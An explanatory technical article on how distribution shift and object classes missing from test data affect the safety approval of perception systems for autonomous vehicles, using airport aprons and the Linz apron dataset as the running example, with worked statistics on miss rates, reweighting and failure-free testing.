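# Distribution shift and unseen object classes in the safety approval of machine perception

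## What a perception benchmark measures and what a safety approval asks

Machine perception is the part of a driverless vehicle, aircraft or robot that turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings. Developers usually measure it on a benchmark, a fixed set of labelled sensor data with a scoring rule, which they use to compare perception systems. Most well-known vehicle benchmarks use data from public roads. A safety approval is a decision by a regulator, an assessor or a site operator to allow a system's use under stated conditions. A benchmark does not measure performance under those conditions if its data come from a different setting. For example, a developer might offer road benchmark scores in support of an approval for a driverless baggage tractor at an airport, where objects, lighting and surfaces differ. Distribution shift is any difference between the statistics of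 the test data and those of the place where the system will run.

### From sensor data to labelled boxes

A camera produces a grid of coloured pixels. A laser scanner, or lidar, sends out pulses of light and times their return to build a cloud of points, each with a direction and a distance. An object detector is a program, now almost always a neural network, that turns such data into a list of boxes, which are rectangles in an image or cuboids in the space around the vehicle. Each box has a class name, such as "car" or "person", and a confidence score. The network learns to produce these boxes from examples in which people have drawn and labelled them.

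*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) describes how a typical detector produces about a thousand candidate boxes per image, then drops those with confidence below a threshold. Developers usually set this threshold where the benchmark score is highest. Many designs also remove duplicate boxes around the same object. The planner, the software that chooses path and speed, works from the remaining boxes.

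A closed-set detector can report only the classes on a fixed list. It is trained to find those classes and treat everything else as background. If a detector trained on road scenes is shown a belt loader, the low vehicle with a conveyor that carries bags up to an aircraft's hold, it may report nothing, label one wheel a motorcycle, or draw a correct box around the whole machine and call it a truck. The last error is the mildest because the planner still has an object to brake for. *Open-Set Object Detection By Aligning Known Class Representations* (2024) gives a standard example of mislabelling, in which a detector with horses but no zebras on its list may report a zebra as a horse.

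Detectors often report nothing when shown an object outside their listed classes. Montoya and colleagues ran a widely used detector, trained on the BDD100k collection of road scenes, on everyday photographs chosen for their unlisted objects. It reported nothing in 59% of the photographs from one collection and 45% from another. These were not driving scenes, so the percentages do not carry over to an airport. They also understate the problem in one respect, because a single stray box in a photograph counts as a report even if the detector missed the unlisted object. After cleaning up the test, Montoya and colleagues found that unlisted objects resembling a listed class were easier to locate and more likely to be mislabeled, while the detector mostly reported nothing for very different ones. If that pattern holds at an airport, the detector would tend to label the belt loader a truck and miss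 a tow bar lying on the ground.

Lowering the threshold enough to detect the tow bar would also make the detector report a good deal of bare ground as objects. *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) measured the gap between a detector's confidence scores for objects and its scores for empty background. The gap was 0.53 for listed objects but only 0.13 for unlisted ones. With a separate score for whether any object is present, whatever its class, the gap for unlisted objects widened to 0.54. Class-free obstacle detection builds on the same idea by detecting occupied space or any solid object without classifying it.

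### Average precision and missed people

To score a detector, software compares its boxes with those that people drew. The usual measure of fit is intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. According to Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, a box commonly counts as correct above 0.5 or 0.7. A box that fits no labelled object is a false detection, and a labelled object without a fitting box is a miss. Three ratios follow:

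- precision = correct boxes / all boxes reported
- recall = objects found / all labelled objects
- miss rate = objects missed / all labelled objects = 1 − recall

Precision and recall both depend on the confidence threshold. A lower threshold usually means fewer misses and more false alarms. Average precision (AP) summarizes performance across all thresholds as the area under the curve of precision P against recall R, AP = ∫ P(R) dR from 0 to 1. Benchmarks compute AP for each class and average over the classes to get mean AP. However, a vehicle in service runs at one threshold, and mean AP does not show how often it would miss a person at that threshold and a particular distance.

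Take a made-up test set with 100 people in it, 20 of them within 20 m of the vehicle and 80 farther off.

| Detector | Missed within 20 m | Missed farther off | False boxes | AP | Miss rate, everyone | Miss rate within 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 20 | 10 of 80 | 0 | 0.90 | 10% | 0% |
| B | 8 of 20 | 2 of 80 | 0 | 0.90 | 10% | 40% |
| C | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 11 | 0.90 | 0% | 0% |

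Detectors A and B raise no false alarms, so their precision stays at 1 until recall reaches 0.9 and then falls to zero, which gives an area of 0.90. Detector C finds everyone but adds about one false box to every nine correct ones at all thresholds, so its precision is always 0.9 and its area is also 0.90. The three detectors would tie in a benchmark table, although B misses 8 of the 20 people the vehicle could reach first. Even A's result for those 20 people, with no misses, is weak evidence. If they are a random and independent sample, a true miss rate of almost 14% is still compatible with that result at 95% confidence. This rate is the upper confidence limit, the highest failure rate compatible with the test result at a stated confidence level.

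In *ROD-Dataset*, Zandi, Azami and colleagues (2026) compared six small detectors on street obstacles as a pedestrian encounters them. One detector had the highest recall (0.889) and another had the highest mean AP (0.882), so a buyer who chose by mean AP would not have picked the detector with the fewest misses. They also warn that a few abundant classes can dominate an aggregate score and hide a rare class that the detector keeps missing.

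Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* that an automated vehicle at 30 km/h needs 22 m to stop for a person: 12 m of braking on a slippery surface, 4 m covered while the computer processes the image, and 6 m for the vehicle's own length and a margin. They trained 44 detectors, eleven from each of four designs, and separately scored how well they detected clearly visible people within that distance. The usual score on their benchmark is a miss rate averaged over several levels of false alarms, so lower is better, and it depends mostly on distant pedestrians. The design that came second on the usual score, at 10.5%, came last for people within stopping distance, at 2.8%. The design with the worst usual score, 11.6%, missed 1.9% at close range, against 1.6% for the leader. The error ranges of the top three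 designs overlap, so their close-range order is uncertain. The standard selection of test cases is more troubling, because its rules about how much of a person is visible can exclude someone standing directly in front of the car.

Some researchers have tried to make the score reflect how dangerous each miss is. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) weights each missed car by how close it is and where it is heading. A car right next to the test vehicle gets a weight of 0.98, while one within 30 m that is heading elsewhere gets 0.60. This corrects the weighting, but the score still covers only the recorded scenes.

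### The question behind an approval

A safety approval depends on whether the risk, meaning the likelihood of harm combined with its severity, is acceptable for a particular vehicle at a particular site with particular safeguards. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), engineers usually list the hazards, estimate how likely and how serious each one is, and then design measures against them. The report adds that perception built with machine learning will never be perfect and that the rest of the system has to allow for this. Whether a miss rate is acceptable therefore depends on the whole system and where it is used. A detector that overlooks one person in fifty might be tolerable on a tractor that moves at walking pace and stops when its bumper touches something, but not on a bus travelling at 50 km/h.

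*Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), which the engineering company HORIBA MIRA and its partners wrote for the UK Department for Transport, recommends against a single numerical limit for acceptable risk. It says the manufacturer and the operator should instead argue for the safety of each deployment on its own facts, for example by comparison with a competent and careful human driver. They do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A safety case connects the evidence to the claim and exposes gaps between them. The evidence can include a benchmark score.

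*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) shows what a requirement looks like inside a safety case, using a simulated emergency braking system as a worked example. Once the radar has found an object less than four seconds from collision, the pedestrian detector may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it must not miss any pedestrian within 80 m in more than one image. The developers adapted the figures from an earlier academic design, so the form of these requirements is more instructive than their size. They specify a distance, a situation and a time span, none of which AP specifies.

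The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a system is designed to work, such as places, weather, light and kinds of traffic. The deployment site is the actual place where the system will run, including its conditions. To distinguish the two, HORIBA MIRA asks for a second document, the "target operating domain", that describes the actual route or area. In its example, a vehicle is designed for roundabouts with a radius between 4 and 25 m. If a survey of the route finds a roundabout with a radius of 3.8 m, the site is partly outside the ODD, and someone has to change the route or the vehicle. There is still a risk that the survey can miss something.

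HORIBA MIRA concludes that a developer who has tested only in Greenwich and Coventry should not get approval for a route in Milton Keynes where the vehicle has never driven. Some of the companies and groups it consulted objected that testing at every site would make the business hard to expand, and wanted to get approval once and deploy anywhere. HORIBA MIRA conceded that good evidence from similar sites may reduce the amount of local testing, but for the foreseeable future it may not replace it. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar position from measurement theory. It argues that the conditions of a test are part of the claim the test supports, and that a claim about wider conditions needs further evidence, however accurate the original data.

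### How a site can differ from the test data

An airport apron, the paved area where aircraft park for loading and refuelling, differs from a street in several ways. These differences have separate names because they call for different remedies. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) explains them in words and in terms of probability.

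In covariate shift, the frequency of inputs changes but the correct answer for each input stays the same. A benchmark of mostly daylight scenes contains few images of people in reflective vests under floodlights, but a detector used on an airport apron at night encounters thousands. The correct label is still "person", but more of the detector's inputs are now of a kind that was less common in its training data.

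Shiny surfaces produce specular reflection, which sends light off in one direction, as a mirror does, instead of scattering it. A laser pulse that strikes a polished fuselage or wet concrete at a slant may therefore never return to the scanner, and a camera may record a mirror image of something elsewhere.

Label shift means that the object classes change in frequency while each class looks the same as before. For example, traffic cones are rare on most streets but may stand around every parked aircraft. If a detector misses 2% of cars and 20% of cones, it misses 2.9% of these objects overall where 95% are cars and 5% are cones. The same detector misses 14.6% where 30% are cars and 70% are cones.

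Concept shift is harder to spot, because the correct answer for the same input is different at the new site. A system that labels a picture of empty pavement "free to drive" on a street must label the same picture "keep out" behind an aircraft with its engines running, because the exhaust can knock a vehicle over. No number of additional street pictures would teach the system the difference.

Finally, a site may contain unseen classes, which are kinds of object missing from the training data, the test data or both. On an apron, these might include belt loaders, tow bars and wheel chocks. Hodge and colleagues count a newly added class as a form of label shift. Treating it separately is more useful for an approval, because a class missing from the test data has no test results to work with, not even the few that a rare class would have.

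It also matters whether the class is missing from the training data, the test data, or both. If tow bars are missing from the training data but labelled in the test data, the detector will probably do badly on them, and the test will show this. If they are in the training data but missing from the test data, the detector may well find them, but the test doesn't measure how often. If they are missing from both, the benchmark score would be the same whether the detector finds every tow bar or none. If unlabelled tow bars appear in the test images, missing one doesn't lower the detector's score, but a correct box around one counts as a false detection.

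No list of classes settles this permanently. The National Academies point out that many of these machines work in open worlds, where new kinds of object appear even while the system stays inside its operational design domain (ODD). Engineers respond with out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike the training data, and with runtime monitors, separate functions that check during operation whether the system is still within the conditions of its approval. Both can make mistakes, so they need evidence too.

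For airports, railways and other settings without their own benchmark, the practical question is when a miss rate measured elsewhere is good enough evidence to support an approval, and what other evidence or safeguards are needed when it is not.

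## The assumptions needed to apply test results at a new site

A miss rate measured in one place applies to another only if the two are alike in the respects that affect it. The simplest assumption, which Hodge and colleagues call the closed-world assumption, is that training data, test data and the data in service all come from the same distribution. If it holds, the benchmark's miss rate is also the site's miss rate, apart from sampling error. It plainly does not hold between a road benchmark and an airport apron. Weaker assumptions can sometimes replace it, but each needs its own evidence.

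### Reweighting the test results

Suppose a detector misses 1% of people by day and 4% by night. On a benchmark where 10% of the people appear in night scenes, its overall miss rate is

0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 4% = 1.3%

At a site where 45% of the people appear at night, the same detector has a miss rate of

0.55 × 1% + 0.45 × 4% = 2.35%

An assessor can calculate the second figure without taking pictures at the site, as long as someone knows how much of the work happens at night.

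The general method gives every test example a weight, called the density ratio:

w(x) = p_site(x) / p_test(x)

Here x is an input, and the two probabilities are how often inputs like x occur at the site and in the test data. The estimated miss rate at the site is the weighted share of missed objects. In the example, each person in a day scene has a weight of 0.55/0.90 = 0.61 and each person in a night scene 0.45/0.10 = 4.5. Analysts cannot write down such probabilities for whole images, so they often estimate the ratio by training a classifier to tell unlabelled site images from benchmark images.

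Mohri's *Advanced Machine Learning* lecture slides give two conditions for this kind of correction. The right answer for each input must be the same at the site as in the test data, and every input that can occur at the site must also be able to occur in the test data. The second condition is usually called overlap. If the right answer changes, as it does for empty pavement behind an aircraft with running engines, the weights are correct but they multiply the wrong verdicts. If overlap fails, p_test(x) is zero for some inputs at the site, so no test example can be weighted to represent them.

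Coarse categories can hide both problems. "Night" can mean a street with lamps or a floodlit apron full of reflective vests, and the 4% miss rate carries over only if the detector misses people equally often in both. Splitting the data further by lighting, distance and clothing makes the assumption more plausible but leaves fewer examples in each group. If the benchmark contains 1,000 people, 100 of them at night, and the detector misses 4 of those 100, the result is compatible with a true night miss rate of almost 9% at 95% confidence. That would raise the site's overall miss rate from 2.35% to about 4.6%.

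The same arithmetic handles label shift, with classes in place of times of day, as in the earlier example of cars and traffic cones.

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, tested reweighting on text rather than images. Their classifiers sort users' requests by purpose and answer only when a confidence score is high enough. They measured precision, the share of answered requests that the classifier gets right, against a target of 0.90, and coverage, the share of all requests that it answers. In one experiment they raised the proportion of out-of-scope requests, which fit none of the classifier's categories, to 30%. With the old thresholds, precision fell to 0.753. Reweighting with exactly known ratios restored it to 0.935, but coverage was only 0.455. With ratios estimated from data, coverage was higher, at 0.687, but precision reached only 0.867, below the target.

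In another experiment, the inputs stayed the same, but a fraction of the classifier's confident, correct answers were turned into errors. The density ratio was therefore 1 everywhere, and reweighting changed nothing. Only recalibrating on new labels helped. With 5% of those answers turned into errors, it brought precision back to 0.913 at a coverage of 0.517. At 10%, no threshold passed the test, so the system answered nothing. Waiting for a monitor to detect the shift was no substitute for new labels, because the monitor detected a 2.5% shift of this kind within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

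The percentages come from text classifiers and would be different for a camera, but the division between repairable and unrepairable shifts follows from the formula, so it applies to perception too. The repair gives more weight to out-of-scope requests in the calibration data, so it worked only because such requests already made up 6.25% of the pool that supplied those data.

### Unseen classes

An apron with belt loaders and tow bars is in that position if the test data contain neither. Let q be the share of objects at the site that belong to classes missing from the test data. Then

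site miss rate = (1 − q) × known miss rate + q × unseen miss rate

If q = 5% of objects belong to unseen classes, and the detector misses 1% of known objects and 60% of unseen ones, the total miss rate is 0.95% + 3% = 3.95%. About three quarters of the misses then come from the unseen 5%. The 60% is only an illustration, but the benchmark results are consistent with it. The test data establish only that the total lies between 0.95%, if the detector finds every unseen object, and 5.95%, if it finds none.

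Without tests on the missing objects, a cautious assessor would have to assume that the system misses all of them. Suppose the site can tolerate a miss rate of 2% and the miss rate for tested classes is 1%. Then q, the share of objects that belong to untested classes, can be no more than about 1%. A survey could support that limit. If 300 objects picked at random from those the vehicle will meet all belong to tested classes, the upper 95% confidence limit for q is about 1%. The sample has to cover the whole year, though, because a survey in July would find no de-icing trucks.

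Even a well-drafted operational design domain can include conditions that the model has not learned or that the test set does not cover. Hodge and colleagues distinguish the conditions a system is meant to handle from the subset its model has learned. For a car developed for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign is outside the domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may have appeared in too few training images for the model to learn it. Similarly, specifying "airport aprons, day and night" as the domain does not ensure that the test set includes belt loaders.

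Someone therefore has to collect examples, and the number needed grows quickly if each class must pass separately. Priye and colleagues calculated it for a requirement that the error rate stay below 10%, with a 5% risk of wrongly certifying any group. If the true error rate is 5%, a single group needs 179 examples to have an 80% chance of passing. With fifty groups, each needs 450. A detector that barely meets the requirement needs far more. If its true error rate is 9%, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407 examples.

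### A bound on the error at the new site

Reweighting needs a known relation between the two places. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked what one can prove with much weaker assumptions. Their result concerns a classifier h that gives a yes-or-no answer, such as "person" or "no person", and that belongs to some family of possible classifiers H. They call the place with labelled data the source and the new place the target. With probability at least 1 − δ,

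ε_target(h) ≤ ε_source(h) + ½ d + 4 √[(2D ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m] + λ

The left side is the error rate at the new site. On the right, ε_source(h) is the error rate where labels exist, which a benchmark can estimate.

The quantity d measures how different the two places are for classifiers in the family H. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of the images from each place, and half of d is the largest difference between those two fractions over all pairs. If two classifiers that detect people disagree on 2% of road images and 12% of apron images, half of d is at least 10 percentage points. Unlabelled images are enough to estimate d, because measuring disagreement doesn't require knowing which classifier is right.

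The square root accounts for the limited number of those images, m from each place. D, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the family is. Ben-David and colleagues tested their ideas on product reviews, using a simple linear classifier with D = 1,601 and up to 6,000 unlabelled reviews of each type of product. With δ = 5%, the square-root term comes to about 9. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound that large is useless. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 98 million unlabelled examples from each place, and it would take more for a modern detector, which is far more flexible than a linear classifier. Ben-David and colleagues said that they had much too little data for meaningful numbers and used the bound only for its shape.

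The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors in the two places that any single classifier in the family can achieve. It is small if one classifier could do well in both, and concept shift makes it large. For example, the road and the apron might produce exactly the same pictures, but for 10% of them the right answer might be "free to drive" on the road and "keep out" on the apron. Then d is zero, because no classifier behaves differently on identical pictures. But every classifier gets each picture in that 10% wrong in one place or the other, so λ is at least 10%.

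An assessor cannot estimate λ from unlabelled images of the apron, because the estimate depends on how well the best joint classifier does at the new site, and measuring that requires correct labels there. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a classifier from elsewhere. In their experiments they assumed that λ was negligible, because words of praise mean much the same in reviews of books and of kitchen goods. For perception, an assessor would need a comparable reason, from outside the bound, to believe that the correct labels match between sites.

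The theory also shows that enough labelled target data can make source data useless for training. For the linear classifier, with a total divergence of 0.715 between the two places, Ben-David and colleagues calculated that this happens at 3,130 target examples. Beyond that number, adding source examples, even an unlimited supply, worsens the guarantee. The number depends on the classifier and the divergence.

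### Accuracy on the line

Error rates in practice are often much more regular than the bound requires. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and tested each one on data like its training data and on data from elsewhere. When they plotted the two accuracies against each other, on axes that stretch the regions near 0% and 100%, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line for many pairs of datasets. For a test using small photographs of everyday objects and a newly collected version of that test, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models. For satellite images from later years, scored on the worst-performing region of the world, it accounted for 98.4% among 162 models. The fit was looser for wildlife cameras at new locations, where the line accounted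 for 88.1% of the variation among models that had first trained on a large general image collection and 53.6% among models that had not.

The better detector in one place is usually the better one in the other, which supports using a benchmark to choose between detectors. The benchmark does not give the error rate at the new site. The line relating accuracy at the two sites generally runs below the diagonal, so accuracy drops at the new site by an amount that depends on the pair of places. Finding the line for a particular airport requires labeled images from that airport. Most studies of this relationship use the same classes in both places, so they do not cover unseen classes.

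Accuracy on familiar data does not always predict accuracy at a new site. Miller and colleagues trained models to recognise tumours in tissue images and tested them on images from a hospital that had supplied no training data and used different staining and imaging procedures. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% on the new one. The spread remained after averaging ten training runs of each model. A change of camera or lighting at an airport resembles this case more than it resembles a newly collected set of ordinary photographs, so an assessor has little reason to assume that accuracy on familiar data will predict accuracy there.

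Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, together with many irrelevant features, can be enough to make the models that do best on familiar data do worst on new data.

Developers who retrain a model on local images need to know whether a design that scores higher on a benchmark is also a better starting point. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) retrained 19 network designs for six practical tasks, such as grading eye disease and classifying satellite images. On four of the six tasks, scoring ten percentage points higher on ImageNet, the best-known image classification benchmark, was associated with a gain of less than half a point. Extra training data or artificially varied images often helped more than a newer design.

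Several methods try to predict accuracy at a new site without labels. One, by Baek and colleagues, uses how often two networks give the same answer, which can be measured without labels. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) explains that when accuracies fall on a line, these rates of agreement fall on a line with the same slope and intercept. The method fails when the models rely on a spurious correlation, a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data, such as a typical background. The networks then make the same mistakes, so agreement lies above accuracy and the estimate is too high, which is the dangerous direction for a safety approval.

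Work from 2025 has improved these methods without removing that weakness. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared a range of them and found that they fail when a strong spurious correlation separates the subgroups in the data. Within single categories of a picture collection, where no such correlation was present, they ranked models fairly well, with average rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.79. The method in *ALSA* (2025) had an average error below 10 percentage points on every dataset tested, while each competing method exceeded 10 points on at least one. An error of that size may be small enough to detect a collapse in accuracy, but it is far too large to distinguish a miss rate of 1% from one of 4%. *ALSA* also acknowledges that no method of this kind can guarantee a correct estimate under all conditions.

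High accuracy also does not show that a model will flag unfamiliar inputs. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 image classifiers and found that accuracy and out-of-distribution detection improved together only up to 76.19% accuracy, the level of a standard network. Above that level, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08).

### Failure-free distance

An operator can avoid the problem of transferring benchmark scores by running the vehicle at the site and counting failures. Often there are none, and the question is what a clean record proves. Suppose the vehicle fails at a constant rate of r per kilometre, and what happens on one kilometre does not affect the next. The chance of covering a distance d without failure is then

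e^(−r·d)

The higher the rate, the smaller this chance. The upper confidence limit is the rate at which it has fallen to 1 − C, where C is the confidence level:

e^(−r·d) = 1 − C, so r = −ln(1 − C) / d

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so a record of 10,000 km without failure supports an upper limit of 3 failures per 10,000 km, or about one in 3,300 km. It does not support a limit of one in 10,000 km, though people tend to read it that way. The same formula helps interpret distance thresholds such as Singapore's for driverless airport vehicles.

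*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) discusses the best-known use of this calculation, by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Human drivers in the United States had a fatality rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. This means that a vehicle with a higher rate would have at most a 5% chance of driving that far without a fatality, not that there is a 95% probability that the vehicle is safe enough.

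Applying test results at a new site depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that the rate is constant, which excludes software updates that change how the vehicle behaves. The second is that the mix of situations stays the same, so a limit based on distance driven on dry summer days applies only to dry summer days. Independence between tests matters less than it might seem, because the calculation can include an assessor's doubts about it. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) derives conservative limits in this way.

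Someone also has to notice the failures during testing. If a tractor narrowly misses a tow bar it never detected, its record for that kilometre shows no failure. Needless braking is also hard to count. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that a safe outcome after braking does not show that the braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. They studied logs that record only that a safety monitor failed, without separating missed hazards from false alarms. Claims based on such logs can be dangerously optimistic, even when the assessor tries to interpret the logs cautiously.

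### When the mix of situations changes

The assumption of an unchanged mix can be relaxed if each test belongs to a known category. Nuclear engineers needed this for reactor shutdown systems, because emergencies may occur at the plant in different proportions from those in the test programme. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, use "test profile" for the proportions in the tests and "operational profile" for those in service. For a perception system, the categories might be "person by day", "person at night" and "vehicle in rain".

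Let n_i be the number of tests in category i, all without failure, p_i the category's share in service, and q_i its unknown failure rate. The chance of seeing no failures at all is roughly e^(−Σ n_i·q_i). For the clean record to remain plausible at confidence C, the sum Σ n_i·q_i can be at most −ln(1 − C). This works like a fixed budget of possible failures, and the cautious assumption is that they all sit where they would do the most harm in service for the fewest tests. The upper confidence limit is then

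max(p_i / n_i) × −ln(1 − C)

If the two profiles match, p_i/n_i equals 1/N for every category, where N is the total number of tests, and the formula reduces to the usual −ln(1 − C)/N.

Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 failure-free tests in five categories, one of which has only 6 tests, or 0.2% of the total. With matching profiles the 95% limit is 0.1%. If the rare category could make up 10.2% of the situations in service, the formula multiplies that limit by 51, to about 5%, and an exact calculation gives 4%. The 3,000 tests are then worth no more than 59 tests in the right proportions. Extra tests can make up for this, at a price that depends on where they go:

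| Test plan | Number of tests | 95% limit if any category may gain 10 percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 3,000 | 4.0% |
| 300 extra tests of the rare category | 3,300 | about 0.2% |
| 300 extra tests of every category | 4,500 | 0.1% |

Adding 10% more tests removes most of the problem if they are all in the neglected category, but almost none of it if the assessor spreads them in proportion to the original mix. The calculation must also use the worst category rather than a sum over all categories. Bishop and Povyakalo show that an older formula that uses such a sum gives a limit of 0.2% for the original plan, about a twentieth of the true limit.

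When little is known about the site, more tests are needed. If an assessor knows only that no category exceeds 20% of the situations in service, showing with 95% confidence that the overall failure rate is at most 0.1% takes about 600 failure-free tests in each category, however rare. With fifty categories, that makes 30,000 tests, ten times as many as with a known mix.

The method assumes that the failure rate within each category is the same in testing and in service, so "person at night" again has to mean the same thing in both. A category with no tests uses none of the budget. Its failure rate could be 100%, in which case its whole share in service counts as failures, as in the worst case for unseen classes.

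### Adding what assessors already believe

Evidence from distance driven accumulates slowly, but assessors usually know something about a system before it has driven at all. Bayesian statistics can use this knowledge by starting with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updating it with the test results. However, few assessors could defend a complete distribution, and when testing produces no failures, the result depends heavily on which one they choose. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor commits only to a limited statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is below this target", and the calculation uses the least favourable distribution consistent with that statement.

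Zhao and colleagues applied this to the RAND question. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before any road tests, that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. Then 69 million failure-free miles, instead of 275 million, are enough for 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. If the prior confidence is only 10%, the requirement rises to 476 million miles.

A car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would have a 47% chance of covering 69 million miles without a fatality, so the road test is weak evidence. It raises the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1. Most of the final confidence was there at the start, so the approval is only as good as the design reviews, simulations and earlier systems behind the initial 90% confidence. The method does limit what can be claimed, because no amount of fatality-free driving can support a claim better than the target in the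 original statement.

Less demanding targets require fewer test miles. Zhao and colleagues found that fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles are enough to support a limit of one failure per 1,000 miles, given 90% prior confidence that the rate is below one per 10,000 miles. The standard calculation needs two to three times as many. Such targets may suit vehicles in restricted places. In *Bootstrapping confidence*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) give the examples of a self-moving crane in a factory and a heavy truck in an open mine, where simpler surroundings make development and assessment easier. They add that the safety requirements can still be extreme, for instance in a chemical plant.

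The method also covers a move to a new place. Zhao and colleagues imagine a car that has driven 69 million failure-free miles in City A and will now drive in City B. The assessor believes with confidence φ that City B is no more dangerous for the car than City A. If φ is 100%, the car needs no further miles. At 99%, it needs about 19 million in City B. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what City A required. This last figure is so high because the assessor's strong prior belief was about City A, and only the weaker belief about how the two cities compare applies to City B.

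More driving in City A does not always help, either. Beyond a certain distance, each extra clean mile there increases the number of miles required in City B. The car might still be almost perfect in City A but slightly too dangerous in City B, and a very long clean record in City A is more likely for such a car than for one that is merely good in both cities.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, considered a milder change, in which the same vehicle operates in the same city but moves from winter to summer. In their example, difficult situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and on that basis they set φ at 90%. Unlike the two-city example, theirs also assumes 80% prior confidence that the vehicle meets its target in each season separately. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the confidence that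 the vehicle fails in fewer than one scenario in 1,000 is 84.4% without winter evidence and 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. Those 1,000 winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and more winter scenarios would add little because the benefit levels off.

This gain is modest even though the case is favourable. The roads, the vehicle and the kinds of object are the same, and weather records can support the claim that summer is easier. A developer who applies a record from public roads to an airport apron has no such statistics to support φ. Aprons have lower speeds and fewer members of the public, but they also have jet exhaust, reflective surfaces and objects that the vehicle has never encountered. Until someone has tested the vehicle on those, an assessor can hardly defend a number for the claim that the apron is no worse.

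## The Linz airport dataset, a benchmark recorded in the working environment

Recording the benchmark on the apron is the simplest way to avoid comparing an apron with a road. Researchers at the Austrian Institute of Technology (AIT) did this at Linz Airport. One aim of their project, according to AIT's *Factsheet AUTILITY*, was to automate a transport train between the airport's air freight depot and its apron. The images in AIT's *Apron Dataset* (2022) date from 2020. In *Towards Scene Understanding for Autonomous Operations on Airport Aprons*, Steininger, Kriegler and colleagues describe how they made the dataset and how well the first detectors performed on it. To their knowledge, it was the first dataset to cover the whole apron instead of concentrating on aircraft.

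### Recording and labelling

The team fixed ordinary dashcams inside the windshields of two container transporters in regular service. The cameras recorded only while the engines ran and produced 1,715 sequences over six months in spring, summer and autumn, mostly at five images per second. The team discarded redundant and irrelevant material, which left 1,209 sequences, and chose 10,098 images from these for labelling. Annotators drew boxes around more than 169,000 objects in 43 classes, about 17 per image, focusing on objects up to 100 m away. They also noted the time of day, lighting and weather of each sequence and the quality of each image.

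The viewpoint, traffic and floodlights are therefore close to what an automated transporter at Linz would encounter, but the mix of scenes differs because the team took 25% more images from busy sequences, 50% more from very busy ones and correspondingly fewer from calm ones. To estimate a miss rate for normal operation, an assessor would have to reweight the results, giving a busy scene a weight of 1/1.25 = 0.8 and a very busy one 1/1.5 = 0.67. Reweighting is safer than usual here because the team set the sampling rates, so nobody has to estimate them.

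Weighting the data cannot make up for the lack of winter recordings. The National Academies' *Airfield Vehicle Service Road Design and Operations* (2025) lists de-icing trucks and snow removal vehicles among the vehicles that use service roads at US airports. Snow removal vehicles can be 72 feet (22 m) long. The proportions of aircraft, passenger buses and freight vehicles may also have been unusual in the recording year, 2020, because the COVID-19 pandemic cut air traffic.

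### Road classes and apron classes

A developer without apron data would probably start from a road benchmark such as nuScenes, which Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) recorded on streets in Boston and Singapore. It has labels for 23 classes, but its detection task uses only ten: car, truck, bus, trailer, construction vehicle, pedestrian, motorcycle, bicycle, traffic cone and barrier. The table matches these ten by name and shape with groups of objects from Linz and with vehicles on the National Academies' list, but a detector might not follow the same matches.

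| Object on or near the apron | Listed by | Nearest nuScenes detection class |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Steininger and colleagues | Pedestrian |
| Specialised cars and trucks | Steininger and colleagues | Car, truck |
| Container trolley | Steininger and colleagues | Trailer, loosely |
| Freight container | Steininger and colleagues | None |
| Aircraft | Steininger and colleagues | None |
| Traffic sign | Steininger and colleagues | None |
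| Fuel truck, catering truck | National Academies | Truck |
| Aircraft tractor | National Academies | None close |
| Boarding stairs | National Academies | None |
| Cargo loader | National Academies | Construction vehicle, loosely |

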